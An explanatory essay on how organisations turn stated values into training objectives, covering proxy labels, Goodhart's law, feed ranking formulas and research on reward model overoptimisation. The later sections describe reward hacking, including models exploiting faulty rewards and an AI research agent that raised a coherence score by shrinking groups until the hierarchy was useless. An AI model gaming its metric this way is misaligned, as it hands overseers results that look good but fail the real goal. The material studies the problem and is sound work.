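# Choosing training objectives that follow an organisation's stated values instead of convenient metrics

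## What a training objective is and why convenient measures get chosen

A training objective is the quantity that training pushes an AI model to raise or lower. A model is a large set of adjustable numbers that turn an input, such as an email, into an output, such as the probability that the email is spam. To train it, a program runs the model on an example, gives the output a single score, and changes the adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that improves the score. It repeats this with more examples, often millions of times. A quality that the score leaves out has no influence on training, however much the people in charge care about it.

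Organisations usually care about more than the number their system is trained to optimise, and say so. A hospital group announces that extra help should go to the patients who need it most. A social network says it wants people to feel connected. These are stated values, which are things an organisation says, publicly or in writing, that it wants its system to serve. But databases rarely record need or connection, so somebody picks a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the value, such as money spent on care or comments per post. This happens early, and the people who pick the proxy often don't see it as a choice about values.

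### Labels, ranking formulas and rewards

In a prediction model, the training objective depends on labels, the recorded outcomes that the model learns to predict. A spam filter is trained on old emails that people have labelled "spam" or "not spam", and the objective is to reduce the gap between the model's probabilities and those labels. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) treats spam as an easy case because people roughly agree on which messages are spam, but they agree much less about who is a good employee.

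A social media feed has a ranking formula, a weighted sum of predictions that decides the order of the posts. Take a formula with invented weights:

score = 1 × P(click) + 10 × P(comment)

Here P(click) is the predicted probability that this user clicks on this post. A post with a 20% chance of a click and a 1% chance of a comment scores 0.30. A post with a 10% chance of a click and a 5% chance of a comment scores 0.60 and ranks higher. Cutting the weight on comments from 10 to 1 reverses the order, with scores of 0.21 and 0.15, though the predictions are the same. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a write-up of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report that the core of a real formula is typically a weighted sum like this one, often with hundreds of further terms and adjustments.

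Nobody can write down the right answer to every request a chatbot might receive, so developers collect people's judgements. People compare two answers and pick the one they prefer, or users press thumbs-up. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements. The chatbot then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more common. Training therefore increases predicted approval, and truth and usefulness affect the score only as far as the people judging could recognise them and cared about them.

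### From a stated value to a target

*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for organisations that want to check their own systems, distinguishes between a system's ideal target and its actual target, which teams can easily confuse. The ideal target is what the system should predict or produce to serve its purpose, and the actual target is the variable its training data contain. A systematic difference between the two causes label choice bias. In health care, where many systems predicted the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for their need of it, Obermeyer and colleagues found this bias far more common than failures to hit a well-chosen target. They expect the same in other fields, because lenders' data include income but no variable called "creditworthiness", and criminal justice data include arrests.

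*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes how one project turned a value into a target. It draws on fieldwork at a large American e-commerce company, where one of the two researchers worked as a data scientist for six months. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. Its managers wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads. Some staff thought quality depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the desired car in stock. They settled on defining a good lead as one that the particular dealer would be able to finance.

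That was a sensible target, but few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, so there was too little data to train on. Credit scores seemed the next best target. CarCorp had them for about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges, because US law barred it from getting exact scores without each person's consent. The ranges from different suppliers also overlapped. The business analysts then pointed to the accepted wisdom in the market that approval becomes much more likely above a score of 500. CarCorp used that threshold to sort leads into two classes, and defined a good lead as a person with a score above 500.

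Passi and Barocas call this a chain of proxies. There was a practical reason for each proxy, usually what data existed. The model did little better than chance on leads near the threshold, and the company eventually halted the project. By then, one analyst was attributing the failure to the difficulty of telling one low credit score from another, an explanation that no longer addressed what makes a lead good. Management researchers call this surrogation, in which people start to treat a measure as if it were the thing it measures.

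### Goodhart's law and Kerr's folly

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. The reprint, Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, describes the trouble that followed when the British authorities changed their approach to monetary management in 1971. Goodhart claimed that a regularity found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains this with wedding rings. Sales of rings in April predict weddings in June, and births a year or so after that. If a government restricted ring sales to reduce births, couples would marry without rings or have children without marrying, and the correlation, though real until then, would disappear. The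 best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about British universities in 1997. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in a glossary of open research, gives the sentence and its page.

In the same year as Goodhart, the management scholar Steven Kerr described the problem from the perspective of the organisation that sets the reward. In the updated version of *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, Kerr (1995) argues that people and animals find out what earns a reward and then do it, or pretend to, "often to the virtual exclusion of activities not rewarded". Universities that hope for good teaching but promote staff for publications should expect staff to put publishing first. Professional pride and a sense of what the employer meant can limit this effect in employees, but a model in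 training has only the reward, so it is more exposed to the problem. How far the proxy then diverges from the value depends on the proxy's statistical properties and on how strongly training optimises for it.

### Four levels at which a metric can be an objective

"The company optimises for clicks" can mean that clicks are in the annual goals, in the code, or both. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four such levels.

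| Level | What the metric does there | Typical period | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company goal ("topline objective") | Sets the aim of a team or the whole company | Ongoing | Daily active users, revenue, share of views going to content that breaks the rules |
| Long-run comparison ("holdback objective") | Compares users who got a team's new features with a holdout group who did not | 6 to 12 months | Change in daily users, views or quality |
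| Launch decision ("launch objective") | Helps decide whether one change goes live | 1 to 2 weeks | Change in clicks, views or quality |
| Ranking formula ("value function objective") | Orders the items on the screen | Every time the feed loads | Predicted click, predicted quality |

Only the last row is a training objective in the strict sense, or close to one. The others decide which formulas survive.

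YouTube's use of watch time shows why the level at which a metric is applied matters. From 2012 the company ranked videos by a mix of clicks and watch time, and until 2016 it also had a company-wide goal of a billion hours of viewing a day. At some point it added a judgement about quality to the ranking formula by lowering the scores of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group. A launch rule that allowed no loss of watch time over the usual week or two would probably have blocked the change and kept the quality judgement out of the formula, even though a longer comparison on the same metric favoured it. Facebook saw the opposite pattern when it removed some quality terms from the feeds of a random group of users: views were up by about 0.4% after a month, but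 overall activity was down after two years. Both results concern what kept people coming back and don't establish that anyone was better off.

A company can also announce a value in good faith and still run a system that pursues something quite different, because the value can lose some of its meaning as it is turned into a metric. Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* reconstructs Facebook's changes of 2018, which began with research on well-being. Mark Zuckerberg gave product teams the goal of increasing "meaningful social interactions", and a model then predicted which posts would produce them. Survey panels judged what was meaningful, but users had no say in whether this was the right metric.

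### Why the convenient measure usually wins

One reason organisations choose a convenient measure is that the data for it already exist. Brookings' *To stop algorithmic bias, we first have to define it*, by researchers who have audited many algorithmic systems, describes organisations using convenient proxies like cost because health itself is hard to measure. CarCorp used credit ranges because they were already on its server, although it could have paid dealers to report their decisions and its data scientists had advised it to invest in collecting them.

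Speed matters just as much when choosing a measure. A click is recorded within seconds and a launch experiment ends within a fortnight, whereas changes in well-being are slow and small. According to Cunningham and colleagues, even large changes to ranking typically move broad outcomes such as well-being or polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. By a common rule of thumb, a test needs about 6,400 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.05, and 160,000 to detect one of 0.01. All of them must answer a survey, while the server logs everybody's clicks at almost no cost. Cunningham and colleagues cite a Facebook document that describes measures of users' sentiment as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

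Clicks are also easier to attribute than return visits. If somebody clicks on the third link, engineers can attribute the click to the system, which put the link there. If the same person comes back the next day, the cause might be the links, the weather or a friend's message. Engineers can't easily train on an outcome when they can't tell which of the system's actions produced it.

A convenient measure is also easy to defend in a meeting, because it has a plain definition and a chart. Its biggest convenience may be that nobody has to argue about the value itself. Standard checks tend to make the measure look sound, because a team normally tests a model on data labelled in the same way as its training data. Passi and Barocas give the example of arrests as a label for crime. If policing is biased, the accuracy score reflects how well the model predicts arrests and hides how badly it predicts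 crime.

### The case for simple proxies

Some of the best-known engineering advice in the field recommends convenient measures, so choosing them is not in itself careless. In *Rules of Machine Learning*, Google's guide to good practice, Zinkevich distinguishes a metric, which is any number a team cares about, from an objective, which is the metric the algorithm optimises. In Rule 12, he tells teams not to overthink the choice of objective. He argues that most metrics rise together early in a project. If a team optimises for clicks, time on the site will probably go up as well, so there is little to gain from agonising over the balance. In Rule 13, he recommends a first objective that is simple, observable and attributable, such as whether the user clicked the link, downloaded the app or marked the item as spam. He advises against training directly on whether users are happy or their well-being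 is improving. He grants that these matter, but says they are too hard to measure and that connecting them to the objective takes human judgement.

Another reason he gives is that teams often don't know their true objective. They think they do, but once they see what the new system produces, they want to change the objective, and colleagues disagree about it. A simple objective at least makes clear what the team is adjusting. SE-ML's *Capture the Training Objective in a Metric that is Easy to Measure*, a short engineering guideline, adds that complicated metrics become tangled and hard to interpret.

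A convenient measure can also be the better statistical choice because it supplies more data. Suppose an online shop records 100,000 visits, 5,000 clicks on a product and 100 purchases. A model trained on purchases has only 100 positive examples, and much of what it learns will be noise. A model trained on clicks has fifty times as many. Clicks are a slightly wrong target, but the error this introduces may well be smaller than the error from having so little data. *Predicting with Proxies* (2018) describes the same trade-off in medicine, where surveying patients gives more reliable outcomes than diagnosis codes but is expensive and reaches only a small group. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) extends the point to decisions, showing that choosing actions by their link to a proxy can work better than estimating effects on the true outcome from scant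 data.

Zinkevich acknowledges that the guide's advice has limits. Once the easy gains are gone, some metrics rise while others fall. He imagines an engineer whose new feature raises the app install rate, but the team drops it at the launch meeting after somebody points out that daily active users have fallen by 5%. If a team keeps improving the number it optimises and then deciding not to launch, he says, the objective may need revising. He also recommends measuring problems that existing metrics miss. If staff think a search shows too many joke apps, for example, people should label and count them. He warns, however, that no metric shows where the product will be in five years.

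The case for a simple proxy therefore depends on what else the team measures. Alice's colleagues caught the problem because they had a second number, and because dissatisfied users could leave, which changed that number. Without these conditions, "don't overthink it" is poor advice. When a model trained on cost passes over a patient for extra care, the patient doesn't close an account, so the team's metrics won't show the mistake unless somebody has separately measured how sick the patients are.

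## How a measure comes apart from the value it stands for

A proxy can track a value closely in all the data a team has and still fail once training optimises for it. Training pushes a model towards outputs with high scores, and outputs with very high scores are unusual. They may differ in important ways from the ordinary cases where somebody checked that the proxy and the value agreed. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms by which this happens. Several can operate at once, but it helps to tell them apart because more data or a more accurate measure will fix only some of them.

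### Four mechanisms

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the value plus some error, so selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team by height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest candidates are unlikely to be the best players. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this mechanism unavoidable because every inexact measure has some error.

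Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches conditions in which the old relationship between the measure and the value no longer holds. Wind gauges, for example, may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed they were designed for. Their readings predict damage well in ordinary weather, but anyone who relied on them in a severe storm would expect far too little damage. The same happens when a team fits a simple formula to a narrow range of data and then uses it far outside that range.

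Causal Goodhart happens when someone changes the measure directly instead of selecting by it. A college that admits students with high marks will mostly get students who have learned more. But if a teacher raises marks by altering them, nobody learns anything, because marks don't cause learning. Similarly, restricting the sale of wedding rings fails to reduce births, because buying rings doesn't cause births.

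Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with goals of their own. In the standard story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras. Some people began breeding cobras to collect it, and the country ended up with more cobras than before.

### When the proxy is the value plus noise

The regressional case is easy to calculate. Suppose each option has a value drawn from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its proxy score is that value plus an independent error drawn from the same distribution. A team sees only the proxy scores and picks the option with the highest score.

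| Number of options | Winner's average proxy score | Winner's average value | Average value if the team could choose by value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The winner's value is half its score because value and error vary equally, so each contributes half of an unusually high score on average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. When value and error are independent, normal and average zero:

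expected value = proxy score × variance of value / (variance of value + variance of error)

If the error had three times the variance of the value, only a quarter of the score would be real.

The proxy overstates the team's gain, and the overstatement grows as the team searches harder. The value keeps rising too, so this kind of noise makes the result disappointing but not harmful, and searching a million options is still better than searching a thousand. *Embedded Agency* treats regressional Goodhart as the easiest mechanism to deal with, because a team that knows how noisy its proxy is can use Bayes' rule to correct for it. Here that means halving every score. Halving corrects the team's expectations but doesn't change its choice, because the same option still ranks first. The correction improves the choice only when some options have noisier scores than others.

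*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this mild outcome depends heavily on how the error is distributed. If an option has a proxy score of 10, and value and error are both normally distributed, the likeliest explanation is a value of 5 and an error of 5, because a single deviation of 10 is far rarer than two of 5. If the error is instead heavy-tailed, extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. An error of 10 might then be only 16 times rarer than an error of 5, while a value of 5 is still about 270,000 times rarer than a value of 0. The likeliest explanation is now that the option has an ordinary value, near 0, and an error near 10.

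Kwa and colleagues prove that, as the required score rises, the average value of the options that reach it returns to the average of all options, which is 0 here. The proof assumes that error and value are independent and that the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the value's. Under these conditions, a team that kept searching for higher scores would, in the limit, gain no value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimising is merely useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm. They prove that the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal determines which law applies.

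As a safeguard, chatbot developers often subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the model's answers drift from those of the original model. They usually measure the drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as the probabilities differ. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. A model can behave almost exactly like the original but very occasionally produce an answer with a huge, mistaken reward. Its average reward can then be arbitrarily high, with a KL divergence close to zero and no gain in value. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the value, and the value is unbounded, relaxing the penalty far enough makes the average value arbitrarily high.

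Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. Scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model, for example, roughly followed a bell curve. The researchers could not search every possible answer, so a heavy tail might still exist. They also doubt that real errors are independent of value, and without independence, light tails don't guarantee a good result. In one of their examples, the error averages zero at every level of value but affects only options whose value lies between −1 and 1. The highest scores then go almost entirely to mediocre options whose errors happen to raise their scores, so searching harder eventually stops finding better options.

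### When the proxy leaves something out

Some proxies omit part of the value. Let *a* and *b* be the amounts of two good things that compete for ten units of a resource, so *a* + *b* can be at most 10. The value is √*a* + √*b*, so more of either is better, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. The proxy counts only *a*.

Suppose the value is √*a* + √*b*, but the proxy measures only *a*. A system that starts with 2 units of each has a value of 2.83. Using idle resources to raise *a* to 8 increases the value to 4.24. Raising *a* from 8 to 10 requires taking the last 2 units from *b*, which lowers the value to 3.16. The highest possible value is 4.47, with 5 units of each. The proxy and the value rise together for most of this process, so a team that tested the proxy early would find nothing wrong with it.

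*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result about such omissions. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world, and their utility rises continuously with each. A constraint limits which combinations are feasible, and each attribute has a minimum value. Within these limits, a system maximises a proxy that rises with some of the attributes but omits at least one.

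The theorem requires the set of feasible states with utility of at least *u* to be compact (closed and bounded) for every level *u*. Loosely, if the world moves far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or undesirable. Situations that meet this condition typically have diminishing returns in every attribute. Under this condition, for any *u*, any such proxy and any omitted attribute, optimisation eventually drives utility to *u* or below, provided that the omitted attribute's floor is low enough.

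The loss can be unlimited only if the omitted attribute can get arbitrarily bad. In the example with *a* and *b*, neither amount can fall below zero, so the damage is limited. The final value of 3.16 is still better than the 2.83 at the start, but a team that began with 5 units of each would end up worse off.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with an imaginary content feed. Its utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, which all compete for users' limited attention. The designers optimise only revenue and engagement quality. Utility rises at first, then drops below its starting level, and the same happens if they optimise any other pair. The equations are assumptions, so the example shows only how a feed could go wrong.

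They also prove that two remedies work within the model. If the system can hold the omitted attributes constant, every gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. Setting limits on each proxy roughly approximates this in practice. If the system can't hold them constant, people can replace the proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that currently matter most to them. Utility then improves at every step, as long as the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often people intervene. The proxy has to change because an attribute that mattered most at the start may matter little once there is plenty of it.

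Neth (2026) objected that the model considers only proxies that leave attributes out, although a simplified proxy could include all of them. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) examine proxies that rise with every attribute people care about but trade them off at different rates than people do. Their result concerns the Pareto frontier, the set of feasible combinations where no attribute can rise without another falling. They prove that, when the feasible combinations are bounded, some proxy of this kind drives human value to a given level or below if and only if at least one point on the frontier has a value that low.

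In the example with *a* and *b*, the frontier consists of all the ways to divide the full ten units. Its worst points are the two ends, where one thing gets everything and the value is 3.16. The proxy 2*a* + *b* counts both things, but maximising it gives 10 units of *a* and none of *b*, because a unit of *a* always adds more to the score than a unit of *b*. The proxy 2√*a* + √*b* also gives *a* double weight, but it includes the diminishing returns. Maximising it gives 8 units of *a* and 2 of *b*, for a value of 4.24 out of a possible 4.47. In this example, getting the diminishing returns right matters far more than getting the weights right.

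Cross and colleagues imagine a restaurant run by an AI agent whose objective depends on both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction. Some proxies that rise with both are highest when the agent serves as many meals as it can and satisfaction is at its lowest. In a separate result, the proxy matches human values to within any chosen tolerance, except in an arbitrarily small share of possible states. A disastrous proxy still exists, because it can have a narrow spike where human value is lowest. These theorems prove that such proxies exist, but they don't establish how likely training is to produce one. Cross and colleagues don't consider the spike natural, and they expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned when the match is close.

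Rewarding a step on the way to a goal can also lead a system to avoid the goal itself. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), reaching the goal earns a large reward, but a very long wait follows. The proxy reward matches the true one, except that it also gives a twentieth of the large reward for every turn the system spends at the preceding step. If the wait lasts 100 turns, reaching the goal earns only about a hundredth of the large reward per turn, so the system gets more reward by staying at the preceding step.

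### Why a completely safe proxy is so rare

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when raising a proxy could never lower the value it stands for. They study reinforcement learning, in which a system takes actions and receives rewards. A policy is the system's rule for choosing actions. Two reward functions are hackable on a set of policies if they rank at least one pair of policies in the set in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. A tie under either function doesn't count as opposite.

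Skalse and colleagues study the set of all policies, including those that act partly at random, in environments with finitely many states and actions. They prove that the proxy and the true reward are unhackable on this set only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. The result also holds for any set of policies that contains an open set, which is roughly a region where every action's probability can shift slightly in any direction. Considering only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

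The result does not apply to a finite set of policies. If at least two policies in the set lead to different behaviour, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that isn't constant and ranks the policies differently from the true reward. The set of all deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, is one example. Some infinite sets with no open region also allow useful unhackable proxies, but not all do.

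Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. If the robot either always cleans a given room or never does, a proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher on it than cleaning both other rooms. If the robot can choose rooms randomly, the two-room proxy is hackable too. A robot that cleans only the attic every day averages 1 point on both the proxy and the true reward. One that cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on nine randomly chosen days out of ten averages 0.9 on the proxy but 1.9 on the true reward.

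Optimising a realistic proxy need not end badly. A proxy counts as hackable if it reverses the order of even one pair of policies, however small the loss and even if training would never reach either policy. The definition also covers reversals that aren't worrying, such as a policy with a low proxy score and a very high value that training never discovers. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". But the theorem does rule out a general assurance, based on the proxy alone, that every increase in its score will be safe. They therefore recommend restricting the available policies, limiting optimisation, or using methods that don't optimise a reward at all.

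*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. It applies to proxies that correlate with the true reward under the policy the team starts from. Such a proxy is hackable only if fully optimising it leaves the true reward lower than it was under that policy. Going from 2 units of each good to 10 of one and none of the other would therefore not be hacking, because the value still rises from 2.83 to 3.16. A team could pass this test and still have trained well past the point where the value was highest.

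### How over-optimisation looks in reward models

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation in GPT-3 language models, which are now several generations old. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), called the gold model, to label 100,000 pairs of answers in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels to serve as proxies for the gold model. They then optimised answers against each proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

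They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold scores closely followed these curves:

best-of-*n*: gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(α − β log *d*)

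Here α reflects how quickly the score rises at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Both curves rise and then fall. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-*n* curve peaks at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5 and returns to zero when *d* is 5. In best-of-*n*, *d* grows slowly with the number of answers, from about 2.4 for 1,000 to 3.2 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

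Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation, and more training data generally helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less, and models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at nearly the same KL divergence. A KL penalty did not raise the gold score at a given divergence. It worked much like early stopping, though this may depend on the training settings.

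Independent, normally distributed error can't by itself explain the downward part of the curves, because the value would then keep rising with the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and optimisation will then produce answers far longer than anyone wants. They had seen this problem in other experiments. Kwa and colleagues likewise suspect that errors in reward models depend on the value. Because a model stood in for people in the experiment, the curves don't include any gap between what people approve of and what they want.

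Newer research has clarified how far a given amount of data can take a model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the gain over the original model. If *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and *K* is the permitted KL divergence, then the gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*)

The test used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted the results with an R² between 97% and 99%. It implies that a team should let *K* grow roughly in line with log *M*. Beyond that point, the data can't support any more improvement, and further optimisation risks making the answers worse. By the same formula, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the maximum gain by only about a quarter.

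The evidence on larger models is mixed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a finding that a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimises less than a 1-billion-parameter model when both train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It also cites experiments in which more capable agents often exploited faulty rewards more than weaker agents did, earning higher proxy scores but lower true rewards. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the field, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) find that over-optimisation persists across training methods and model sizes. They suggest that the cause is the compression of many qualities, such as truthfulness, safety and tone, into a single score. A valid proof and a fabricated one can then receive the same score, and training favours whichever is easier to produce. If this hypothesis is right, it would explain why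 a larger model alone doesn't solve the problem.

This problem can also occur without a learned reward model. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an AI agent that ran experiments to improve a system for sorting items into a hierarchy of groups. The metric rewarded coherent groups, and the agent found that it could raise the score by making the groups smaller. At the deeper levels they shrank to single items, which made the hierarchy useless. The team limited the number of levels and added another metric, but in 15 runs with more than 150 iterations, the agent never met the targets for coherence, genre purity and group size at the same time. The researchers concluded that the targets conflicted. More tuning couldn't resolve that, so somebody had to decide what the hierarchy was for and which of its qualities mattered most.

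## Writing down the target before choosing the data

A team that starts from its database tends to define success as something the database contains. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore recommend writing down the ideal target before working with any data. Standard accuracy checks won't reveal a wrong target, so someone has to specify the right one.

A statement like "we put patients first" doesn't do that, because no result could contradict it. A useful target is specific enough to be wrong about, meaning that a reasonable person could look at the results and see that the system had failed. Five questions, taken in order, lead from the statement to such a target:

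1. What decision or output does the system produce?
2. Who does it affect?
3. What would a perfect system know or do?
4. What would count as failure?
5. What evidence would show it?

### From a promise to a target

A hypothetical health service has promised to "reach the people who struggle most to reach us" and is considering a model that predicts which patients will miss appointments.

The health service first needs to decide what it will do with the predictions. In an example from Obermeyer and colleagues, a team lead describes an algorithm as a "risk engine" for finding patients who need attention, and the developer's brochures show that it predicts medical costs. Its purpose becomes clear only when somebody asks which decision the team makes with it. The health service could double-book the slots of patients who probably won't come, or offer those patients a free lift. To double-book,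 it needs to know who will be absent, but to offer lifts, it needs to know whose attendance a lift would change. A patient who forgets appointments and a patient who lives far from a bus stop may be equally likely to miss one, but only the second needs a lift.

Suppose the service chooses to offer lifts. The decision affects the patients the system scores, and also people who have given up booking appointments and don't appear in the records. A perfect system would identify the patients who will miss an appointment without a lift but attend with one. The staff should write down this ideal target even though no database records it.

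Which errors matter most depends on the decision. Obermeyer and colleagues explain that in emergency triage, an unnecessary quick assessment does little harm, while a missed critical condition can be disastrous, so a triage system should above all avoid misses. An extra-help programme has few places, and giving one to the wrong patient takes it from somebody else, so both kinds of error matter. If the health service has plenty of drivers, its lifts are more like triage.

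In the triage case, emergency physicians and nurses first listed the serious conditions they wouldn't want to miss. Doctors and data scientists then translated the list into diagnoses, laboratory tests and outcomes that the hospital recorded. Using these measures, they found that the existing triage system caught critical conditions much better in white patients than in Black patients. The health service could test its own system by offering lifts to a random half of its patients and comparing attendance. If the patients with the highest scores gain no more from the offer than everyone else, the system is missing its target.

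### The four-column table

Obermeyer and colleagues ask organisations to list each system in a table, with its ideal target, its actual target and the risk of bias from any gap between them. In one of their rows, the ideal target is appointments that patients miss by choice, and the actual target is any missed appointment. The risk of bias is high because some groups face more barriers to attending. The same columns work for three invented organisations, with the last column widened to cover any harm from the gap.

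| System | Ideal target | Actual target | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health service: chooses patients to offer a free lift | Patients who would miss the appointment without a lift and attend with one | Any missed appointment in the past two years | High. Forgetful patients get lifts they don't need, and people who have stopped booking have no recent record |
| Newspaper: orders the stories in its app, having promised to "help readers understand the decisions that affect them" | Stories that leave the reader able to explain such a decision accurately | Clicks on the headline | High. Readers click before they read, so a misleading headline can score as well as a good story |
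| Maker of a chat assistant: generates answers, having promised "honest help" | Answers that are correct, admit doubt where there is doubt, and help with what the user is trying to do | Thumbs-up from users | High for medical or legal questions, which users can rarely check. Lower for code that they run at once |

People can disagree with these rows, which is their main advantage over the promises. An editor might object that the newspaper's ideal target doesn't cover the crossword or the football results. The newspaper could widen the target or apply it only to news. Either way, it would have the argument before the engineers built anything. Brookings recommends keeping both targets in a central inventory, along with each system's owner and the population it serves, so that later staff can see what each system was supposed to do.

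### Testing the measure against the target

Once a team has written down its ideal target, it can assess how well a proposed measure matches that target. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) adapts methods for this from the social sciences. It uses "construct" for something that people cannot observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness, and must infer from things they can, such as pupils' test scores. The inference rests on assumptions, which a team should state and test before using the measure.

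One test is whether the measure is reliable, meaning it stays the same when the construct hasn't changed. Jacobs and Wallach cite a respected New York teacher with over 26 years' experience who scored 6 out of 100 on a measure based on pupils' results, and 96 the following year. They also describe the UK's Universal Credit benefits system, which added up a claimant's wages over a rolling month. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. The developers might have caught this by checking whether a claimant's measured income depended on the day the month began.

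Construct validity is the extent to which a measure of a construct is meaningful and useful. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects, each of which leads to a question about the newspaper's clicks.

| Aspect | What it concerns | A question about clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Whether the results look plausible | Do the ten most-clicked stories look like the most informative ones? |
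| Content validity | Whether the measure covers the whole construct and nothing else | Does a click involve any understanding of the story? |
| Convergent validity | Agreement with other measures that people have already validated | Do readers of the most-clicked stories do best in a short quiz? |
| Discriminant validity | Whether the measure picks up something else | Do clicks mainly follow how alarming the headline is? |
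| Predictive validity | Whether it predicts related facts that aren't part of it | Do readers who click more know what the council decided? |
| Hypothesis validity | Whether it supports what people have good reason to believe about the construct | If explainers inform readers better than news flashes, do they get more clicks? |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use the measure | Do reporters start writing for the click? |

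Validity is a matter of degree, so a team can't treat the list as a set of pass-or-fail checks. Agreement between measures can also mislead. COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that rely on arrests, but all of them would share the fault of treating arrest as reoffending. The chat assistant's maker would have the same problem if it validated thumbs-up ratings against another measure of what users like. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the framework to language models that judge other models' output, where agreement between two judges is weak evidence of validity if both make the same mistakes.

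A written target can also fail if it relies on an "essentially contested" construct, meaning one that people understand in different and sometimes conflicting ways. Fairness is the standard example, and "well informed" may be another. Jacobs and Wallach want the organisation to state which meaning it is using, but they don't require everyone to agree on it. They argue that many disputes about fairness formulas are really disputes about values, and that conducting them in mathematical terms shuts out the people most likely to be affected.

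### What happens when the data don't fit

Problem formulation means turning a goal into a question that can be answered with a model. Passi and Barocas found that it continued throughout a project, although textbook accounts put it mainly in the first phase. They call the result a "negotiated translation" because it depends on people's judgement and on the available data and methods. For example, an employer who wants personable sales staff may end up predicting sales figures because those are easier to monitor.

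Whenever the team changes what the model predicts, it should compare the new target with the original ideal target as well as with the one it has just replaced. At CarCorp, which sold car dealers the details of people who needed loans, each substitution looked reasonable next to the previous one. The difference between "a dealer could finance this person" and "this person's credit score is above 500" is easier to see when the two are compared directly.

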